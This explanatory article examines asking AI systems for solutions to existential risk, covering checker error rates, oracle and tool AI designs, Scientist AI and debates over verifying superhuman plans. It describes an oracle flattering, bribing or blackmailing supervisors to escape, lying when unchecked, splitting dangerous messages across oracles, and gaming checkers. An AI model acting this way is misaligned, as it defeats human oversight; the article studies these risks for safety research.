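# Using AI to generate solutions for existential risk

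## What it means to ask an AI for ways to prevent catastrophe

Using AI to generate solutions for existential risk means asking capable AI systems to propose ways of preventing an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. AI companies already pursue a modest version of the idea. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for building an automated researcher because it could help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and could help build defences against dangerous AI. Anthropic has run AI agents that propose and test alignment methods themselves. The idea's value depends on whether AI systems would produce good proposals and whether people could tell them from bad ones.

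The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave existential risk its standard definition, which is close to the one above, in *Existential Risks*. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) divided such catastrophes into four classes: humanity could go extinct, survive but stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reach a good position and then ruin it. He judged the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes to be extremely small over a century, and attributed most of the risk to human activity, especially future biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

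Philosophers still dispute exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys several definitions, including a loss of expected value and a loss of potential. The choice of definition matters when asking an AI for solutions. A request to prevent extinction would allow a plan in which everyone survives in a permanently stagnant society, an outcome Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe.

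### Proposing and acting

A proposal is an output that people can accept or reject before acting on it, such as a vaccine design written by an AI. If the AI also orders the materials, runs the laboratory and ships the doses, it is acting rather than proposing, and the doses may be in use before a person looks at the design.

Proposals come in very different sizes. Take the danger of an engineered pandemic:

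- A technical method could be a filter that removes viruses from the air of a building.
- A research finding could be that sewage samples reveal a new pathogen two weeks before hospitals notice it.
- A policy could be a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen their customers' orders.
- A whole plan would say what to build first, who pays, how governments verify one another's compliance and what happens if one of them refuses.

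An engineer can test the filter in an afternoon, but the plan is harder to test because it depends on what governments do over decades. Bostrom notes that for some dangers, a single defecting state could cancel the benefit of everyone else's cooperation.

Proposing and acting are hard to separate in practice, because companies let AI agents carry out research as well as suggest it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and in that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviews the record afterwards and refers about fifty cases a week to people. The agents' work is supervised, but very little of it waits for a person's approval.

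Limiting an AI to proposing solutions removes some dangers, but whoever makes the final decision still has to be able to choose well. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even though the genie never cheats or makes mistakes, humanity could still choose a future that looks like the best of all and turns out to be dismal.

### Three ways to fail

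An AI asked for ways to prevent catastrophe may have no good ideas. The best current evidence on where research ideas come from is about building AI models, a related field, and relies on staff's memories. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports what OpenAI's researchers told the company about two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Colleagues in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that the human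 lead would last.

A good proposal may also go unnoticed, because an AI can write a thousand proposals in the time a specialist needs to read one properly. Specialists can't read them all carefully, and a proposal's polish does little to show which ones deserve their attention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work OpenAI's agents had apparently finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

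People may also accept a bad proposal. The AI may have made an honest mistake, or it may be pursuing some aim of its own and writing whatever wins approval. This is usually the worst of the three outcomes. Missing a good idea leaves the danger unchanged, but adopting a bad one uses up money and time, persuades people that they have dealt with the danger, and may do harm of its own.

### The kinds of check

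Whether a bad proposal is accepted depends on the checker, meaning the person, team, test or AI system used to judge whether a proposal is sound. Each kind of check works only under certain conditions, and proposals for preventing catastrophe often fail to meet them.

Formal proof is the strictest way to check a proposed solution. It requires a precisely stated claim and a set of assumptions. A computer can then verify every step, but the proof guarantees the claim only where the assumptions are true. This method suits a claim such as "this software never reads memory it isn't permitted to read", but nobody knows how to state "this treaty will hold" in such precise terms.

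An experiment needs something safe to test on, a measurable outcome, and enough similarity to the real case for the result to apply there. A trial of an air filter meets these conditions if it uses a harmless virus that behaves like a dangerous one. A method for keeping a superhuman AI honest is harder to test, because researchers can try it only on the weaker systems they have.

A forecast needs a question with a clear answer and a date, forecasters with a track record, and a result that arrives before the decision. Without the result, we can learn little from the forecasters' confidence. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, timed software developers working with and without the AI tools of early 2025. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and experts predicted a cut of 38 to 39%. They took 19% longer with the tools, according to METR's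 summary on a page by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between forecast and measurement still matters here because most questions about existential risk will have no measurement to correct the forecast.

Expert judgement needs people who know the field well enough to notice what is missing and have the time to look. In October 2025, senior figures at OpenAI announced that GPT-5, then its leading model, had solved several open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians quickly pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in old papers, and OpenAI's staff deleted their posts, as The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil* reports. Mathematicians could catch the error because the old papers existed and someone could point to them. A month later, OpenAI warned in a collection of case studies that GPT-5 could invent plausible-looking citations,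 mechanisms or proofs, and called expert oversight essential. For a danger without precedent, there are fewer old papers to consult and perhaps no experts in the full sense.

A second opinion needs access to the evidence behind the first, and it adds little if both checkers make the same mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with catastrophic risk from automated research. It later issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. For a larger review, published on 5 November 2026, METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. But Anthropic held the right to redact, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outsiders therefore mostly have to trust METR. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's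 founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, in remarks that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

### Why prevention is hard to test

People learn to manage most hazards by getting things wrong, as when engineers study a collapsed bridge and build the next one differently. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this method doesn't work for existential risks, because nobody remains in a position to apply the lesson. Precautions have to be good enough the first time. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test. There was some concern beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but at the time the only way to test it at full scale was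 to detonate the bomb.

No one can stage the catastrophe to see whether a safeguard works. Smaller events sometimes help. Bostrom notes that scientists can estimate the odds of a large meteor impact from the impacts of small ones, but he finds no precedent of any size for most of the serious risks. Researchers can still test parts of a proposal, such as the filter or the DNA screening, but they then have to infer whether the whole would work, and no experiment tests that inference.

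Even a century without an existential catastrophe would be only weak evidence that a measure to prevent one had worked. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied existential risk typically put the total for this century at 10 to 20%. If the risk is 10%, a government measure that halves it raises the chance of a safe century from 90% to 95%. Someone who thought the measure was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing, and who then lived through a safe century, should raise their estimate that it worked from 50% to about 51%.

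That leaves analysis, and analysis has a limit of its own. Bostrom, drawing on work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, observes that when a study puts the chance of disaster very low, the chance of a hidden flaw in the study may be much higher. The total risk is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose an AI writes a safety analysis that puts the risk of some technology at one in a million, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a crucial error, and in those cases the risk is one in a hundred. The possibility of error adds ten in a million to the risk, bringing the total to about eleven in a million. Better checking would reduce this total by lowering the chance that a crucial error survives, while more careful calculation within the analysis would barely change it.

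### What a good checker lets through

A checker can be right most of the time and still pass mostly bad proposals. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI writes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them good, and a checker passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It passes 9 good proposals and about 50 bad ones, so about 15% of the proposals it passes are good.

In general, if a fraction *g* of the proposals is good and the checker passes a fraction *s* of the good and *f* of the bad, then the good share of what it accepts is *gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*). Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter:

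| Change to the example | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Checker passes every good proposal | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| Checker passes only 1% of the bad | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 100 of the 1,000 proposals are good | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Bad proposals are more persuasive and 20% pass | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| No proposal is good | 0 | 50 | 0% |

Rejecting more of the bad proposals helps a great deal, and so does using an AI with better ideas, but wrongly rejecting fewer good ones hardly helps. In the last row, all thousand proposals are worthless, yet the checker still approves fifty, and nothing in those fifty shows that the AI failed.

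The checker has raised the good share from 1% to 15%, which saves a lot of work if the next step is a cheap and safe experiment on each of the 59. But if the next step is to adopt one of them for the whole world, the odds are more than five to one that it is bad.

The example also assumes figures that nobody has. Measuring how many bad proposals a checker passes requires a set of proposals already known to be bad, and hardly any such sets exist for existential risk. Researchers can measure the rate on problems with known answers and hope it is similar for existential risk. The rate may well rise if developers train the AI on the checker's verdicts, because the AI then learns what the checker will pass.

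### How much research AI systems do now

The newest figures come mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may reflect a change in which tasks its researchers hand over. Anthropic reports that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work ran without people. The closest to an outside figure comes from METR's November review, which also relied on Anthropic's data. According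 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. METR adds that the index behind the estimate may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

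## Asking a confined AI for a plan

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes the whole passage. Gizmodo notes that writers who repeat it usually leave out the proviso, along with the opening claim of Good's paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

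The proviso is circular, because people need the machine's advice when they don't know how to control it, but can rely on that advice only if the machine is already under control. One possible way out is to confine the machine so that it only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and called such a system an oracle. They reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this restricted kind of AI.

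The main difficulty is that people act on the oracle's answers. A clever enough oracle could flatter, bribe or blackmail its users into releasing it, or give advice that indirectly led to its release. In informal experiments, one person played the oracle and tried to talk another, playing the supervisor, into letting it out. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to oracles and argued that even an untrustworthy one would be useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as requests for a mathematical proof. Where checking every answer would take too much work, people could check a random sample and place some trust in the rest. Sampling doesn't work for answers that nobody can check, because a deceptive oracle could lie whenever it expected nobody to check. Bostrom also suggested building several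 oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them gave it. He thought this would help slightly against manipulation. The method suits questions with short answers, but two honest oracles could easily write different plans for preventing a pandemic, and a simple comparison would then reject both.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that an AI that gives advice doesn't need to be confined. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick anyone, because getting the user to take a particular route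 isn't its goal.

Karnofsky distinguished two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, together with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same to be true of an AI as capable as a person. A tool that needed more data could explain what to collect and why, and leave the collecting to people.

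Karnofsky thought a tool of this kind might help so much with designing a safe agent that it would make all earlier theory on the subject obsolete. He was much more pessimistic about building the agent without the tool. Even if a team had an apparently airtight argument that its all-powerful AI was safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way. That reasoning also counts against asking a tool for a century-long plan.

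*Tools versus agents* gives the example of a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person reading the tool's list would reject it. The case for tools is strong when the danger is this obvious, but weaker when an expert would need a year to find a plan's fatal flaw.

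Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the charity, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that a tool might be the best design, but denied that it avoided the hard problems. An AI asked how to do something new can't examine every possible action, so the options it displays depend partly on the request and partly on what its search method finds easily. He gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To improve on that, an AI would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

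Displaying the result is also difficult. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will even fold as predicted. Programmers could require plans that people understand, but Yudkowsky warned that this creates new problems, using an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain and near, and the patient believes it and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, but the answer caused harm even though nobody gave the AI any power to act.

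Yudkowsky also doubted that software would remain an adviser. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone, because asking a person is often not worth the trouble. He has proved right on this point, since AI companies now use agents internally. Karnofsky had heard a version of this objection, that people racing for power would build agents. He replied that the remedy would then be security measures to stop them, since people in such a hurry would ignore safety theory anyway.

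### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers the worst case of manipulation. It assumes that an oracle of unlimited intelligence receives the highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it released. Such an oracle always gives such an answer. The paper then looks for ways to change this behavior without making the oracle useless.

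Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to manipulate people, but also its reason to be right. The counterfactual oracle, the first of their two designs, keeps the reason to be right:

1. People ask about something they can measure, such as the number of flu deaths next winter, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. In most cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer.
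3. Occasionally, with a small probability, the system hides the answer permanently. An automated grader waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

The oracle now gets no reward for manipulating readers. In the ordinary cases, it has already shut down without a reward by the time people read its message, and in the hidden cases there is no reader to manipulate. The oracle doesn't know in advance which case it is in, so it does best by answering as if nobody will read the answer. This holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the grader.

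The reward also has to favour an honest estimate over an exaggerated or cautious one. A suitable reward is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², where *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. The average reward in the hidden cases is then

−Var(*F* | hidden) − (mean(*F* | hidden) − *o*)².

The oracle can't affect the variance, so it gets the most reward by making the second term zero. It does this by answering with the average value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer.

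Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. In their setup, a published prediction partly fulfils itself, because the company then makes 70% of what it would have made anyway, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would do better to predict 10.5 for this company, because publishing that figure produces a profit of 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by choosing a prediction that fulfils itself. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that the state of the actual world no longer affects this oracle's reward,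 so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

This makes the design well suited to warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want the prediction to be self-defeating. Suppose the oracle forecasts two million deaths from a new virus if nobody reads its forecast. People read it, close the airports and make a vaccine, and the deaths never happen. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would score poorly for giving that warning, but the counterfactual oracle would not. The paper also describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so people can read all the real ones.

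Suppose people ask the counterfactual oracle for a plan that prevents catastrophe, and reward it if no catastrophe happens in the next thirty years. In the hidden cases nobody reads the plan or carries it out, so a good plan gets the same reward as a useless one, and the oracle has no incentive to write a good one. A machine could carry out the hidden plan automatically, but then the oracle would be acting on the world with nobody watching. A grader could instead score the text of the plan, but that would reward plans that impress the grader, and a grader that could reliably recognise good plans would already solve much of the problem.

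The counterfactual oracle can still help with plans that people write themselves, if they are willing to test them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. Similarly, a government could ask how many of 500 disguised orders for dangerous DNA a proposed screening rule would catch, and run the test whenever the answer was hidden. It could ask many such questions at once, since the design doesn't limit the length of the output. But it couldn't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. People who needed a forecast urgently would therefore sometimes have to do without it.

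### An oracle with a short list of answers

In the second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people always see the answer, but the oracle can only choose it from a list of answers they believe are safe. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A looser version allows any message below a certain length, if people can estimate how long a message must be before it could do harm.

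Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the reward by asking the oracle which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the next week. If there are *n* companies and the oracle's choice finishes in place *r*, the reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), which ranges from 1 for the best choice to 0 for the worst. Each reward must depend only on the current question, because otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

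Using several oracles can bring back the same danger. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits, enough to pick one of 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Splitting the question this way is safe only if people can check each part before asking for the next.

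A low-bandwidth oracle can't write a plan for preventing catastrophe, because a page of text contains thousands of bits. With five bits, it can only choose among 32 plans that people or another AI have already written. Since the oracle might pick any of them, someone would also have to check beforehand that all 32 were safe to adopt, which is much of the work the oracle was meant to help with.

Rewarding the oracle is also a problem. For research funding, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest paying for the project the oracle picks and for another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison can be entirely subjective, so the oracle can serve goals that people recognise but can't define. But nobody can run two plans for the whole world side by side. A plan's success may also depend on the announcement. If governments sign a treaty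 because the oracle named it, the treaty may succeed even though any other on the list would have done as well.

The design does suit choices that people can test soon. The AI could choose which of 32 safety projects to fund, or predict which of eight air filters will remove the most virus in next month's trial or whether a vaccine will pass its next test. Naming an air filter doesn't change how much virus it removes, so people can take the trial's result at face value.

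### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI that isn't trying to do anything, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke imagined one that is trying to escape and removed the reward for trying. The paper calls its design Scientist AI and compares it to earlier ideas of an oracle.

They argue that an AI is dangerous in the way they fear only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities. They think today's language models don't fit this description because developers train them first to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes lie, and then to earn rewards. Training on human text also blurs the difference between what people say and what is true. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that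 somebody wrote it, and would separately estimate how likely the sentence is to be true.

The system combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the data in terms of causes and effects, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues use the game of Go to show the difference. The rules fit on a page of code and are a complete world model, but working out the best move from them requires a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues expect the same to hold more widely, so learning how the world works should take much less data than learning to answer every question about it directly. The world model could then generate practice examples for the inference machine.

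Scientist AI judges a theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is. In the simplest version, the weight of theory *T* is proportional to

P(data | *T*) × 2^(−length of *T* in bits).

If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the weight. To answer a question, the system averages over all the theories instead of choosing the best:

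P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, *T*) × P(*T* | data).

In a made-up example, people ask whether releasing a modified mosquito would cause serious ecological harm. Under a theory with 80% of the weight, the chance of harm is 1%, and under a rival with the other 20%, it is 60%. The weighted average is 12.8%. A system that relied only on the leading theory would report 1%, and people who trusted it might go ahead.

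Scientist AI could therefore assess plans more freely than either oracle design. People could describe a plan and ask for the probability of each outcome that worried them, without carrying out the plan to give the system its reward. They could also ask the system to suppose that it doesn't exist or has no effect on the world, which removes self-fulfilling predictions. If a probability looked odd, a person or another AI could ask for the reasons behind it, and then for the reasons behind those. However, people may not be able to follow the argument for a superhuman plan.

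Asking Scientist AI for a plan is riskier. Someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a user who keeps asking, carries out each answer and reports back what happened has turned Scientist AI into an agent. Many plans for preventing catastrophe would need this loop, since people have to adjust to what other governments do. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guard, which would withhold any answer whose estimated probability of harm was too high. The guard would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards. The researchers add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

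Most of the system was still a research plan when the paper appeared in February 2025. Researchers had trained neural networks to propose causal theories roughly in proportion to their probability, but only in particular fields and with theories short enough for networks much smaller than leading language models to handle. Bengio and his coauthors knew of no one who had tried these algorithms at the scale of those leading models. They acknowledged that AI systems that must learn their own world model had generally been less successful than those that start with one, as in Go. For the short term, they proposed adapting an existing language model as a guard on AI agents. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI.

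Yudkowsky's objections to tool AI, made thirteen years earlier, also apply to Scientist AI. The safety argument for Scientist AI relies on every question having one correct probability, given the world model, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on people. Real training only approximates that result, and Yudkowsky's point about search was that an approximate answer also depends on the method used to find it. Bengio and colleagues reply that more computing power, which they fear makes today's agents more dangerous, brings their system closer to the correct answer. This is plausible for the networks they cite, but nobody had tested it on a system capable of assessing a plan for the world. Even with perfect training, the probability would be correct only according to the world model, which could leave out whatever makes a plan fail.

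## Whether people could check a plan made by a superhuman AI

Oracles, tools and Scientist AI all leave the final decision to people, so they help only if people can judge the answers. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. In item 30, he claims that no output of an AGI is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it.

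He uses "saving the world" to mean carrying out a *pivotal act*, a single very large task that stops anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. He thinks such an act is necessary because a careful developer can't stay ahead for long. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one can. His example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act must be. He considers using a language model to improve public debate far too weak, because it wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from building an unaligned AGI six months later.

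Preventing an existential catastrophe doesn't always require a pivotal act. A vaccine that ended an engineered pandemic might save humanity without stopping anyone from building an AI, so item 30 doesn't rule out a vaccine design that people can check.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Item 30 and the items around it give this argument:

1. If people could carry out a pivotal act today, they wouldn't need the AI. The act must therefore depend on something that the AI has worked out and people haven't.
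2. At the least, the AI knows that a certain series of actions leads to the result people want, and people didn't know this.
3. The actions take effect in the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell from reading the plan whether its consequences will be good.
4. The AI searches through options that people would never think of, so they can't go through the possibilities themselves.
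5. The AI may be trying to fool them. People couldn't guarantee the safety of a plan by a hostile person as clever as they are, and this planner is cleverer.

Yudkowsky concludes that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plans, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field, and so too weak for a pivotal act. He says he would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Since he doesn't require certainty, pointing out that people accept imperfect checks elsewhere doesn't answer his argument.

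The AI's extra knowledge doesn't by itself show that people couldn't check its plan. People might recognise a good plan that they could never have found, just as someone who has lost a key recognises it when a friend hands it over. The argument that people couldn't check the plan therefore relies mostly on the claim that a plan's consequences depend on a world people only partly understand.

### Why some answers are easy to check

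Some arithmetic problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Someone looking for the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, who divides it by each prime in order, will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051.

The gap between the difficulty of checking prime factors and that of finding them grows enormously with the size of the numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can check them against their product in a split second, but no known method could recover them from the product in a useful time on today's computers. Trying every prime of up to 1,000 digits would mean trying more than 10^996 of them, and even the faster methods are too slow. Much of the internet's security depends on this difficulty.

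It is easy to check an AI's answer when the task is to find the two prime factors of a number, because success is precisely defined and computers can test for it very quickly, even when the numbers are large. Both factors must be prime, and their product must equal the given number. The test gives the same result whoever supplied the factors, so even a hostile superintelligence couldn't pass off wrong ones.

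An AI's answer can be hard to check if the AI withholds the evidence for it. Suppose an AI gives people a 2,000-digit number and claims that it is the product of exactly two primes, but doesn't reveal the primes. Anyone can make such a number by multiplying two primes, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm the claim without them. Whether an answer is easier to check than to produce therefore depends partly on what evidence people require with it.

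### Christiano and Wentworth

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check a superhuman AI's plan. He called it probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or convincingly demonstrating the risk. He expects them to be able to do this before they become catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, people could check a series of research results one at a time instead of a single plan for the world.

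Christiano gave most of his disagreements without supporting arguments, and said his hopes don't centre on this one. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that some of the highest-level questions will have to depend on careful reasoning instead of feedback from experiments. Some alignment research relies on such reasoning, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined how well people could evaluate it.

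John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the general rule that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People often base this rule on NP, a class of problems in computer science whose solutions may be very hard to find but are easy to check. NP includes only problems with easily checked solutions by definition, so it doesn't show that the rule holds for other problems. Wentworth gave the example of a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

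Christiano answered that people can choose what they accept. They can ask for a program that obviously stops and reject any they are unsure about. Similarly, many websites let users write only in a simpler format that can't contain dangerous commands, because it is hard to confirm that a stranger's web code is harmless. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, gives Christiano some formal support by making precise the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking them.

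If people send back every unclear plan, the remaining plans may be too weak to help. Yudkowsky calls this the trade-off between safe and useful, and says that a sponge is very safe but doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Wentworth also argued that checking becomes much harder when someone is trying to deceive the checker. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, he said, only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that people can delegate work safely if they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

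This argument is a good defence of ordinary delegation, but it is weaker for plans that allow only one attempt. If, for example, a plan had ten hidden flaws and checkers had an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they would find all ten only about 35% of the time. A software company can accept those odds because it can fix flaws that are discovered later.

Christiano argued that a flaw that is hard to find, such as a security hole in a program, is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could soon recognise the trick when someone showed it to them. Other AI systems could point out the flaws, which is the idea behind debate. Wentworth doubted that people's experience of confirming flaws proves much, because they would rarely notice when they had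 failed to recognise a real one. Christiano suggested testing people on flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, in fields where someone can later demonstrate the truth. This would measure how well people judge the flaws they are shown, but confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Even in mathematics, checking an ordinary written proof can be slow. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, makes the checking cheap:

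1. A person or an AI writes the definitions and the exact statement of the theorem in Lean.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof that derives the statement from accepted axioms and from theorems already proved.
3. A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone can follow it. A proof it accepts from a hostile AI is therefore as good as any other, unless the AI has exploited a bug in the kernel. People do have to check whether the author has added new axioms or used "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unproved claim through with a warning. Both are easy to find, because Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the placeholder also appears in that list.

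Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what people intended. For the natural numbers, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0, so (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. A person who forgot this rule could ask for a proof about differences and receive a valid proof of something else. Lean's kernel would accept the proof because it has no information about what the person meant.

### The manuscripts OpenAI published

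OpenAI's mathematical results from autumn 2026 are a favourable test of whether people can check work that experts had been unable to produce. On 8 September, the company announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for fluid motion sometimes break down and give a fluid infinite speed. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Scientific American reported that the certification in Lean all but guaranteed the proof was correct.

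That guarantee covers the Lean code, not the paper that people were reading. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mistake is probably harmless here, but the kernel can't detect a mismatch between the code and the paper.

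On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not.

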